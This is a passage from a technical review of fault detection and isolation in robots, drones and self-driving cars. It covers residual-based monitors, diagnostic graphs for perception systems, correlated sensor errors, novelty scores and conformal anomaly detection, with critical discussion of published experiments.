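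Model-based methods, such as the encoder calculation, need no recordings of past faults, and an engineer can interpret a large residual. Their weakness is that they need an accurate model. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) point out in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* that an accurate model of one aircraft is hard to reuse for another type. A single aircraft can also change between flights, for example when a delivery drone carries a different parcel.

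Data-driven methods learn the normal relation between signals. Mitrevski and Plöger tested one on a logistics robot with four powered wheel units. They drove the robot around a university building and trained models of how the electric currents in the wheels normally rise and fall together. For each pair of signals, they set the threshold at the mean residual in training plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then cut the communication lines to two wheels, one after the other. The monitor caught 75.6 percent of the faulty data (its recall), and 88.6 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). Mitrevski and Plöger caution that a model trained on a smooth floor may not work on an uneven one, and assume engineers will train a separate model for each.

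Other data-driven methods learn what particular faults look like. These can identify known faults precisely, but they need many examples and have trouble with faults that were not in their training data.

Knowledge-based methods encode what experts know about the system. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) presents a knowledge-based framework for automated shuttle buses. Its modules check, for instance, how often messages arrive, whether a value is within its limits, and whether a component answers a test request. The framework also records which components depend on which others, and it ignores components that don't matter in the current driving state. Such rules are easy to understand and need no training data. But experts have to write them for each system, and Keipour and colleagues consider such knowledge very hard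 to transfer to a different application or to new kinds of fault.

The categories overlap. Mitrevski and Plöger combine learned residuals with an engineer's description of the robot's structure, and Keipour and colleagues' own detector learns a simple equation during flight.

### Failures injected in flight

Researchers have tested most fault detectors only in simulation, because deliberately causing faults in flight is expensive and risky. Keipour and colleagues caused them in an electric model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan. They modified its autopilot so that a command from the ground could switch off the engine or jam the rudder, the elevator or the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft). A safety pilot could restore all the controls at any moment by taking over.

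The detector works on pairs of signals, such as the roll angle the autopilot commands and the roll angle the sensors measure. It predicts the next measurement from the last second of data, using a linear formula whose coefficients it updates after every sample. It then divides the prediction error by the standard deviation of earlier errors and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 4.5. At 25 samples a second, this threshold would produce roughly one false alarm every 98 minutes for each pair of signals if the noise were perfectly Gaussian. The detector needs at least eight seconds to settle before it can be used.

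Keipour and colleagues flew 22 tests, 17 with an injected failure and 5 without. The detector caught 15 of the 17 failures, or 88 percent, and raised two false alarms in about 29 minutes of flight. One false alarm came shortly before a real failure, and they counted that flight as both a false alarm and a miss. With only 17 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 64 to 98 percent. Detection delays varied widely between types of failure.

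| Failure | Flights | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off | 7 | 2.28 s | 3.37 s |
| Rudder stuck to one side | 3 | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |
| Elevator stuck level | 2 | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| One or both ailerons stuck level | 4 | 3.31 s | 5.6 s |
| Rudder and ailerons stuck level | 1 | 3.48 s | 3.48 s |
| All failures | 17 | 2.02 s | 5.6 s |

A rudder jammed to one side pushes the aircraft off course immediately. An aileron stuck in neutral probably has little effect until the autopilot next commands a roll, which would explain the longer detection delay. The detector was also slow to detect engine failure, perhaps because it monitored only roll and pitch and could detect the lost power only through its effect on them.

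The same researchers published a larger set of recordings, described in *ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019). It contains 47 flights: 23 with engine failures, 14 with jammed control surfaces and 10 without a fault. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, calls ALFA the most commonly used collection of its kind, but lists it as having 24 control-surface faults, apparently by counting the 10 healthy flights among them. ALFA's faults are all sudden, and none are sensor faults. The dataset also leaves out failures from which the safety pilot might not have recovered.

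Researchers still use these flights to compare detectors. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, trained neural networks on some of the flights and tested them on others. Their detector reads four-second windows of 48 signals. It scores each window by how badly one network predicts the data and how badly another reconstructs it. It caught 90.2 percent of the faulty windows, while the best of 11 other methods caught 85.8 percent. Its precision was about 94 percent, judging from the reported F1 score of 0.920, which combines precision and recall.

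These figures count windows, while the 88 percent of 2019 counted flights, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean better detection. The ALFA recordings contain 777 seconds of flight after a fault, or about 21 seconds for each of the 37 faults. A detector that missed the first two seconds of every fault would still catch about 90 percent of the faulty time. Wang and colleagues don't report detection delays and intend their system mainly for reviewing flights afterwards, so their results don't show that detection during flight has become faster.

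Smaller defects are harder to detect than a dead engine. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the blade tips of a six-rotor drone and trained a network on its flight data. The network identified the damaged rotor more than 99 percent of the time and estimated the damage to within 1 percent in about 96 percent of cases. Earlier methods that they review were less successful. One detected rotors that had lost 10 to 20 percent of their effectiveness but had difficulty with losses below 6 percent. Another located damaged propellers with over 99 percent accuracy in simulation but 76.3 percent in real indoor flights.

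### When the comparison misleads

Feedback control can hide a fault because the controller tries to keep the machine on course despite any disturbance. Khalastchi and Kalech give the example of a drone with a stuck aileron. The autopilot compensates and the drone keeps flying normally, but with more drag and higher fuel consumption. A monitor that tracks only the flight path would detect nothing unusual until the autopilot could no longer compensate.

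Comparisons between sensors don't help here either. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) puts sensor faults and actuator faults in different equations, because a sensor fault corrupts a measurement, whereas a fault in an actuator, such as a motor, changes the motion itself. If the delivery robot's left motor weakens, the encoders, gyroscope and camera all measure the resulting motion correctly, so every residual in the isolation table stays near zero. However, the controller has to send the left motor more power than usual for the same speed. A monitor can detect this by predicting each wheel's speed from the command to its motor.

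Wheel slip creates a large residual even though no part is broken. Suppose the robot's right wheel spins on wet leaves and registers 1.15 metres per second while covering only 1.09. The encoders again imply a turn that is 0.12 radians per second too fast, which produces the same pattern in the isolation table as a left encoder losing counts. In *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), a car that tracked its position with only a wheel encoder and a gyroscope did better than some systems that observe the surroundings, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers made the wheels slip.

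*Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) uses the same kind of residual to detect slip itself, which is common when a rover turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. It also checks the slip ratio 1 − v / (rω), where v is the rover's forward speed from its inertial sensors, r the wheel's radius and ω the wheel's measured rotation rate. A ratio above 0.3 or below −0.3 counts as significant. A positive ratio could help to identify a spinning wheel, but a negative one could come from either an encoder that loses counts or a locked wheel that slides. The delivery robot's 6 percent loss would also give a ratio of only about −0.06. Checking whether the residual disappears once the robot is off the wet leaves may be more practical.

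Gradual faults can escape a detector that keeps adapting. Keipour and colleagues warn that their method assumes abrupt failures, probably because it updates its formula after every sample. If an encoder loses slightly more counts each day, such a detector will adjust to the change and treat it as normal. A Kalman filter's estimate can similarly drift along with a bad sensor. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends tracking a moving average of each sensor's score to expose slow degradation. Engineers can also compare current measurements with a fixed model from when the robot was new.

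Finally, the isolation table assumes that only one part fails at a time. Orf and colleagues note that the components a monitor uses to check another component may also be faulty. If a shared power supply makes the encoders and the gyroscope err by the same amount, their readings agree with each other but not with the camera's. This pattern matches the table's column for a camera fault, so the monitor would reject the camera even though it is the only correct sensor.

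## Finding the faulty part of a perception system

Geometry links a robot's wheel encoders to its gyroscope, so a monitor can predict one reading from the other and compute the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. But no equation predicts the image a camera should capture on an unfamiliar street, or how many pedestrians should appear in it, so a monitor of perception usually has to compare parts of the system with one another.

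Errors also spread from one module to the next. If the camera's obstacle detector misses a cyclist, the module that merges camera and radar obstacles may drop the cyclist too, and the first visible sign of trouble is that the car doesn't brake. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes how this makes it hard to trace a car's failure to one module at one moment. Merging several sensors often keeps the car driving safely when one of them degrades, but Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that this hides the problem without identifying the faulty sensor.

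### Diagnostic graphs

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) organise the comparisons in what they call a diagnostic graph. It starts from the modules of the perception system, such as a camera-based obstacle detector, and their outputs, such as a list of obstacles. Each module and each output has one or more failure modes, which are either active or inactive at a given moment. For example, the list of obstacles has a failure mode called misdetection, which is active when the list omits an obstacle or includes one that isn't there. Even a network that runs exactly as programmed counts as faulty here if it overlooks a pedestrian.

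The graph connects these failure modes to tests. Each test checks a few failure modes, called its scope, and either passes or fails. A typical test compares the obstacles that two sensors detect in the area they both cover. The graph can also contain prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. Because the tests use only the modules' outputs, engineers can apply them to a neural network without knowing how it works inside. They must list the failure modes in advance, but they can include a general "unknown" one.

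Fault isolation, which Antonante and colleagues call "identification", matters because the right response depends on the fault. For example, misjudging the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway is less serious than failing to detect a pedestrian ahead.

### A disagreement about a pedestrian

Suppose a car's radar reports an obstacle ahead and its camera reports none. The test that compares them fails, but either sensor could be wrong. The camera may have missed a pedestrian, or the radar may have detected an object that isn't there. The car also has a lidar, which reports an obstacle in the same place as the radar, so the camera now disagrees with both of the other sensors.

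| What is wrong | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Radar and lidar, with the same error | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The results match the first row, so the camera is probably at fault. But they also match the fourth row, in which the radar and lidar report the same ghost. The lidar helps identify the faulty sensor only if two sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

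### Three kinds of algorithm

With many modules and tests, a monitor needs a systematic way to get from test results to faults. The deterministic algorithm of Antonante and colleagues looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that explains the results. If fᵢ is 1 when failure mode i is active and 0 otherwise, the basic problem is:

minimise Σ fᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 over the scope of every failed test

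In the pedestrian case, a camera fault is the only single fault that explains both failed tests. This version ignores tests that pass, because a test can pass even when something is wrong.

The probabilistic algorithm accounts for how often each fault occurs and how reliable each test is. It represents these probabilities in a factor graph, a standard structure for calculating with many linked variables, and searches for the most probable combination of faults. It models each active failure mode as having some probability of making a test fail, and each inactive one as having a small probability of causing a false alarm.

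In an invented example, each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time. A faulty sensor triggers a test that includes it with probability 0.9, and a working sensor does so with probability 0.02. If the car has only a camera and a radar and the test comparing them is triggered, a false alarm is about four times as probable as a camera fault. If the car also has a lidar, which disagrees with the camera and agrees with the radar, a camera fault is about five times as probable as two false alarms. In practice, the algorithm learns such probabilities from labelled examples.

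The third approach trains a graph neural network to label each failure mode as active or inactive. Every failure mode and test result starts with a short list of numbers. The network repeatedly updates each list using the lists of its neighbours in the graph, then computes the labels from the final lists. Antonante and colleagues tried four network designs, including GraphSAGE.

All three approaches can also use tests that span time, for instance by checking that an obstacle doesn't vanish between two moments.

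### How many faults the tests can identify

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active failure modes correctly, provided that no more than κ of them are active. Antonante and colleagues take the conditions for this from older research on computers whose processors test one another. They apply when each test compares two failure modes and gives a reliable result unless both are active, in which case it may pass or fail. With N failure modes, the first two conditions are:

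κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

κ ≤ the number of tests that check the least-tested failure mode

The third condition requires the tests to link groups of failure modes closely enough. If each sensor has one failure mode, identifying one fault takes at least three sensors, and identifying two simultaneous faults takes at least five. Running the same graph over several moments never reduces κ and may increase it.

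The result also depends heavily on the tests. For the graph in their experiments, Antonante and colleagues calculate that κ is 5 if every test fails whenever something in its scope is wrong. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when everything in its scope is wrong, and to 0 if a test may pass whenever anything is wrong. In the experiments, they assumed the last kind of test for their deterministic algorithm, so it ran without any guarantee.

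For the probabilistic and learned methods, they bound the average number of mistakes instead. If a method averages ĥ mistakes on m labelled cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its long-run average is at most:

ĥ + N √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The bound requires the cases to be independent samples of the conditions the car will meet. That is doubtful here, because the researchers recorded the results every 0.3 seconds during runs of a few scenarios.

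### Experiments with Apollo

The experiments used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car had a lidar, a radar and a front camera for detecting obstacles, and a fourth module merged their outputs. Each of the four outputs could contain a misdetection, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong object class. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs. The test for misdetections counted the obstacles in both outputs and failed if the counts differed.

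The researchers stressed the perception system in ten simulated scenarios. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. Another recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. The researchers varied the weather and time of day, collected 1,650 sets of test results, and kept 165 of them for testing. The correct labels could be taken from the simulator's data, which included the true position of every obstacle.

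They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One marks everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty. The other ranks the radar as most reliable, followed by the merging module, the lidar and the camera. It marks only the less reliable side of each failed test as faulty. The table gives the percentage of failure modes that each method labelled correctly.

| Method | All | Outputs | Modules |
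|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 |
| Reliability ranking | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 |
| Mark everything | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 |

The factor graph performed best overall, but it was less than one percentage point ahead of the reliability ranking, which was better at identifying faulty modules. The accuracy on outputs is also less impressive than it looks, because most failure modes were usually inactive. The published percentages are consistent with a test set in which 146 of 1,980 output failure modes were active. On such a test set, a monitor that never reported a failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time. The factor graph found 67 percent of the active failure modes, and 85 percent of those it reported were active.

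The simple rules were better at detecting whether there was a fault. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore use the simple rule to detect a fault and the factor graph to identify it.

All the methods ran fast enough to be practical. The factor graph took about 0.8 milliseconds per diagnosis on a desktop processor, or 2.5 milliseconds when it combined data from two moments. One of the neural networks took about 20 milliseconds, and every other method took less than 4.

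Faulty modules were harder to identify than faulty outputs because the tests examine outputs directly and modules only indirectly. Engineers investigating a failure afterwards have more time and can use the full logs. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a system for such investigations. It reconstructs the traffic scene from the logs, proposes a faulty module, and checks whether the module's behaviour and timing fit the evidence. If they don't, it revises the hypothesis.

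### Could the alarms have prevented an accident?

Antonante and colleagues argue that their monitors could prevent accidents, based on an extra scenario in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the factor graph identified the camera's error 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

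This shows that the simulated car had time to brake, but it never braked in response to an alarm because the monitor only diagnoses faults. The researchers left the response to future work. A car that stopped for every such disagreement might also stop for many radar ghosts, and ten runs with a real deer can't show how often that would happen.

The alarm was also intermittent. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so both showed a clear road and every test passed. The alarm returned only when the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test that would account for the fact that an obstacle is unlikely to disappear just because it leaves a sensor's view.

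### Diagnosis by moving

Some robots can't compare sensors because they have only one suited to a given task. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder began to output wrong altitudes. They propose a method that needs no duplicate sensors.

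1. The monitor computes several numbers from the robot's perception, which they call reliability tests. Examples are the sharpness of the image, the number of recognisable points in it, and the number of points that stay still between frames.
2. For each fault on a list, it predicts the range of results that the tests would give if the robot had that fault in its current position and motion.
3. It compares the actual results with these predictions and updates the probability of each fault.

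The predictions are counterfactual because they describe what would happen if a fault were present, whether or not it is. They must account for the robot's position and motion because the same fault looks different from different viewpoints. A fixed threshold can therefore cause false alarms.

Sometimes two explanations predict the same results, and in the active form of the method the robot moves to tell them apart. Suppose the delivery robot's camera image has a large blank patch, which could be dirt on the lens or a plain wall. While the robot stands still, both explanations fit equally well. If it turns slightly, a wall will shift across the image but dirt will stay in place. Suppose each explanation starts at 50 percent, and the probability that the patch stays still during the turn is 0.9 if it is dirt and 0.1 if it is a wall. If the patch stays still, the probability of dirt rises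 to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90 percent.

Han and colleagues choose the movement by calculating its effective information. For a movement u and a fault i, this is:

EI(u | i) = D_detect(u) + D_isolate(u)

For each fault, D_detect measures how much the test results predicted under that fault differ from those predicted for a healthy robot. D_isolate adds up how much they differ from the results predicted under each of the other faults. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The robot gives more weight to faults that currently seem more probable and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from its planned path. It then searches for the sequence of movements with the highest total.

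They tested the method in a simulation of a spacecraft with one camera flying around the asteroid Apophis. The faults were unwanted rotation of the camera, a broken lens that produced random pixels, and extreme lighting that hid parts of the surface. Each fault had a severe and a mild version. For severe faults, every method, even a simple set of thresholds, identified the cause within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only the active method succeeded. The passive version missed the mild rotation, and random movements worked less well than chosen ones.

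These results are encouraging, but the test was small and favourable. The method assumes that only one fault is present and that it is on the list. The spacecraft also had a model of the asteroid's shape and known landmarks on its surface, so the monitor could predict how the view should change. A delivery robot on an unfamiliar street has no such model. Han and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

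### Sensors that are wrong together

The main objection to comparing sensors is that they may share a blind spot. The camera and lidar that both missed the deer agreed, but both were wrong. The probabilistic model of Antonante and colleagues doesn't represent this well, because two active failure modes make a test more likely to fail in the model, whereas two detectors that miss the same deer make it pass. Their framework allows other models, but to build one that accounts for a shared blind spot, engineers would need to know about the blind spot or have examples of it.

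Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, studied how often neural networks make mistakes on the same inputs. If each of two networks fails with a small probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately:

p_both ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 0.001, both networks fail in one case in a million if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and in about 600 cases in a million if ρ = 0.6. Even with ρ = 0.01, the second network reduces failures only about a hundredfold, however small p is.

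In experiments on small images of letters and objects, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlation most, while using different network designs made almost no difference. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so a confident mistake by one network was nearly always a mistake by the other. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

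They caution that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. That difference is the usual reply to the objection. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that fog causes different errors in cameras and lidar. The camera may miss objects, while the lidar may report particles in the air as objects, so their errors should be roughly independent. This is plausible for fog, but it is an assumption, and in the deer scenario both sensors made the same kind of error. Mud, dirt and insects on protective covers can also cause problems for cameras, lidar and radar, according to Possenti and colleagues.

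*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes separating the sensors into independent subsystems, such as one with cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely by itself. It argues that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant but not independent when they all feed one description of the scene. Separate subsystems would stop an error in one from spreading to the other, but both could still miss the same unusual object.

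Another response is to add tests that don't depend on disagreement. The reliability tests of Han and colleagues can detect a poor image even when every sensor agrees, but they would probably pass a sharp picture of a deer that the detector misses. Antonante and colleagues note that a diagnostic graph can also include a check for inputs unlike the network's training data. Such a check could flag the deer image even if the camera and lidar agreed that the road was clear.

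## Recognising unfamiliar surroundings

A check for unfamiliar inputs gives each camera image a novelty score based on how it compares with the training images. The score should be low on ordinary streets and high elsewhere. Most such scores measure how badly a network reconstructs the image, how far the image's features are from the usual ones, how improbable the image is, or how much several networks disagree about it. As Guérin and colleagues argued, unfamiliarity is at best a substitute for error, and each of these scores only approximates unfamiliarity.

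### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from that list. Engineers train both on ordinary images, so the short list comes to hold what those images have in common. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A large reconstruction error is a sign that the surroundings are unfamiliar. For example, if someone has left a sofa on the pavement, a delivery robot's decoder may reconstruct it as blurred paving stones, producing a large error.

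Harmless detail can also produce a large error. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this score in a simulated car. When the car passed a speed-limit sign during an ordinary drive, the autoencoder rebuilt the sign badly, and the monitor treated the image as unfamiliar until the sign was out of view. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that these autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly, and that much of this detail has no effect on the driving network. He proposes weighting each pixel's error by its estimated influence on that network's output. This should remove some false alarms, but it seems risky, since a pedestrian whom the network overlooks may have little influence on its output.

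An autoencoder can also reconstruct an unfamiliar object well. In the tabletop experiment of Elhafsi and colleagues, some scenes contained an extra object that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head, which the robot arm mistook for a purple block. An autoencoder flagged only 51 percent of these scenes. Elhafsi and colleagues attribute the misses to the visual similarity, but that doesn't explain why the autoencoder flagged only 24 percent of scenes when the extra object looked nothing like a block or a bowl.

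### Distance in feature space

A perception network converts an image into a list of internal features z before it gives an answer. Engineers can record these features for the training images and calculate their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image is from the mean (here in its squared form):

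s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The formula has the same form as the Kalman filter's score for a suspicious sensor reading. A deviation counts for more if the feature normally varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a new image is 5 units from the mean in both. The first feature contributes (5/10)² = 0.25 to the score and the second (5/1)² = 25.

This score can miss a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, because stop signs and billboards both have ordinary features. It missed most of the billboards in the driving simulator of Elhafsi and colleagues. It did better on the strange objects, but the researchers suspect that the simulator's cartoonish rendering made these objects easier to detect.

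The same experiment shows that a threshold set on one group of drives can work badly on another. Elhafsi and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 percent of observations from ordinary drives exceeded it. On the drives that included an anomaly, 37 percent of the observations with no anomaly in view exceeded it. They had used the ordinary drives both to fit the model of normal features and to set the threshold, so the detector had probably learned what those streets looked like.

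Engineers can also train a network specifically for this purpose. Deep support vector data description, which Cai and Koutsoukos tested alongside their autoencoder, trains a network φ to place ordinary images close to a fixed centre c:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training can fail by mapping every image to the centre, which would make every score zero. To prevent this, designers remove certain constant terms from the network and fix the centre before training at the average output of the untrained network.

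### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over images. The obvious novelty score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

so that an improbable image gets a high score. This seems closer to the definition of an out-of-distribution input than the other scores, yet it can fail completely.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports the best-known case. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one version of Glow, a widely used generative model, the analysis implies that no parameter values would fix the problem, so more training wouldn't help. The suggested explanation is that the models capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures show.

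A simple model shows how an unfamiliar image can be so "probable". Each image has 1,000 pixels, which vary independently around mid-grey with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the score is half the sum of the pixels' squared deviations from mid-grey. Nearly every image the model produces scores between about 430 and 570. A uniform mid-grey image scores 0, the lowest possible value, although the model practically never produces one. Thick fog makes a street image smoother and greyer, so a foggy street might score as more normal than a clear one.

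One remedy is to raise an alarm when the score is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to small batches of M images:

s = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average value of −log p for the model's own distribution. The test would catch the grey image. But when the researchers trained Glow on photographs of faces and tested it on the CIFAR photographs, the score of the unfamiliar set was even closer to the expected value than that of new faces. No threshold could then reject the unfamiliar photographs and keep the faces. Two other generative models had less of this overlap, so the result depends on the model as well as on the images.

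### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. The networks should agree on inputs like their training images, while elsewhere nothing in training forces them to agree. If K networks estimate the distance to an obstacle, the score can be the variance of their estimates:

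s(x) = (1/K) Σ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))²

where f̄(x) is their average. Estimates of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres give a score of 2.

For classification, a common choice is the mutual information, which is the entropy H (the uncertainty) of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers:

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

This score separates disagreement from ambiguity. If every network gives a half-hidden shape a 50 percent chance of being a pedestrian, the average answer and each individual answer have an entropy of one bit, so the score is 0. If half of the networks are certain that it is a pedestrian and the others are certain that it is a post, the average answer still has an entropy of one bit but the individual answers have none, so the score is 1.

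In their survey, Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles repeatedly did well in comparisons of uncertainty estimates. They also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that different uncertainty measures respond to different kinds of sensor degradation, which is a reason to combine several measures.

An ensemble misses any error that its members share. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, heavy rain made a network misjudge the distance to a stopped car by almost 11 metres. Five networks trained on the same images of light rain might all have made that error, with almost no disagreement between them. The correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that this is a realistic worry. An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computation of a single network.

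### Conformal anomaly detection

None of these scores has a natural threshold, since a reconstruction error of 40 means nothing until engineers know what errors ordinary images produce. Conformal anomaly detection converts any score into a p-value by ranking it among scores from calibration data. With n calibration scores, the p-value of a new input is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

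If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, then p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level.

The method assumes that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If so, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, and the chance that it is among the five highest is 5 in 1,000. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the general guarantee for an ordinary input:

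P(p ≤ t) ≤ t, for every t between 0 and 1

Unlike the thresholds for the wheel encoders, this does not require Gaussian noise, or any other particular distribution of scores.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score that ignored the image and returned a random number would also satisfy it, but at a level of 0.005 it would catch only 0.5 percent of unfamiliar images. At that level, even a good score would raise 180 false alarms an hour when checking ten images a second.

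The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has just one. With 999 calibration examples and a target false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true rate above 0.9 percent. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that, with a probability chosen in advance, are valid for the engineer's own calibration set, though using them may detect fewer outliers.

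The "+1" prevents a p-value of zero. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out and calculate the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new image's. An image that scores higher than all 2,040 calibration images then gets a p-value of 0, which implies that an ordinary image could never score so high. With the "+1", it would get 1/2,041, or about 0.0005.

### Why video breaks the guarantee

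Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because their real order is far more probable than a shuffled one. As a car approaches a lorry, for example, the lorry grows steadily larger in the real video but would jump between sizes in a shuffled version. Neighbouring frames also show nearly the same scene, so if one ordinary frame gets a high score, the next twenty probably will too. False alarms therefore come in bursts, and averaging over a second of video removes fewer of them than it would if the frames were independent.

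Calibration has the same problem. At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds of driving, perhaps along a single street, and give almost no information about the next one. Engineers could instead treat each drive as one example and record its highest score. Drives on different days and routes may be roughly exchangeable, but 999 calibration scores would then require 999 drives.

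Cai and Koutsoukos try to keep the frame-by-frame approach by combining several p-values into a number M, which grows when many of them are small:

M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

For ε = 1/2, each p-value multiplies the product by 1/(2√p). Ten p-values of 0.5 give a product of about 0.03, while ten of 0.005 give about 300 million. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, each factor averages exactly 1, so ordinary driving should not make M grow.

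Cai and Koutsoukos's distance-based detector takes its p-values from the last N frames. They acknowledge that these frames are not independent, and assume that over a short enough period they differ only by noise. But such frames all show the same scene, so an unusual but harmless scene still makes all their p-values small together. The autoencoder-based detector generates N slightly different reconstructions of the current frame and calculates a p-value for each. This doesn't add much independent evidence either, because all N reconstructions come from one image. For example, the badly reconstructed speed-limit sign raised M more in the autoencoder-based detector than in the distance-based one.

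Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent, even if the inputs are independent. Bates and colleagues show that this can raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values. With a target rate of 5 percent and three times as many inputs as calibration examples, the actual rate approaches 20.5 percent as the numbers of inputs and examples grow.

### A test in simulated rain

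In Cai and Koutsoukos's main experiment, a simulated car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. A network used camera images to estimate the distance between the cars, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The network had trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The rain rose above 20 in 92 of the 200 test drives. It affected only the images, not the car's grip on the road.

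Both detectors raised an alarm in all 92 drives with heavy rain. They raised false alarms in at most 2 of the other 108 drives, depending on the settings. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, after the rain level passed 20.

These are good results, but they cover very little driving. The ordinary drive that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds, so 108 drives of that length would total about 13 minutes. They also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings that gave a short delay, apparently on the same 200 drives. The test involved only one kind of change, which grew steadily in one direction.

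In a second experiment, researchers painted black lines on the simulated road to mislead a driving network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives, but only 69 ended in a crash. The lines were unfamiliar in the other 36 drives too, so the score could not distinguish attacks that led to a crash from those that did not.

The distance-based detector was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder-based detector took about 37 milliseconds with 10 reconstructions and about 75 milliseconds with 20. The time with 20 reconstructions is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in the braking experiment.

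### When detection cannot be learned

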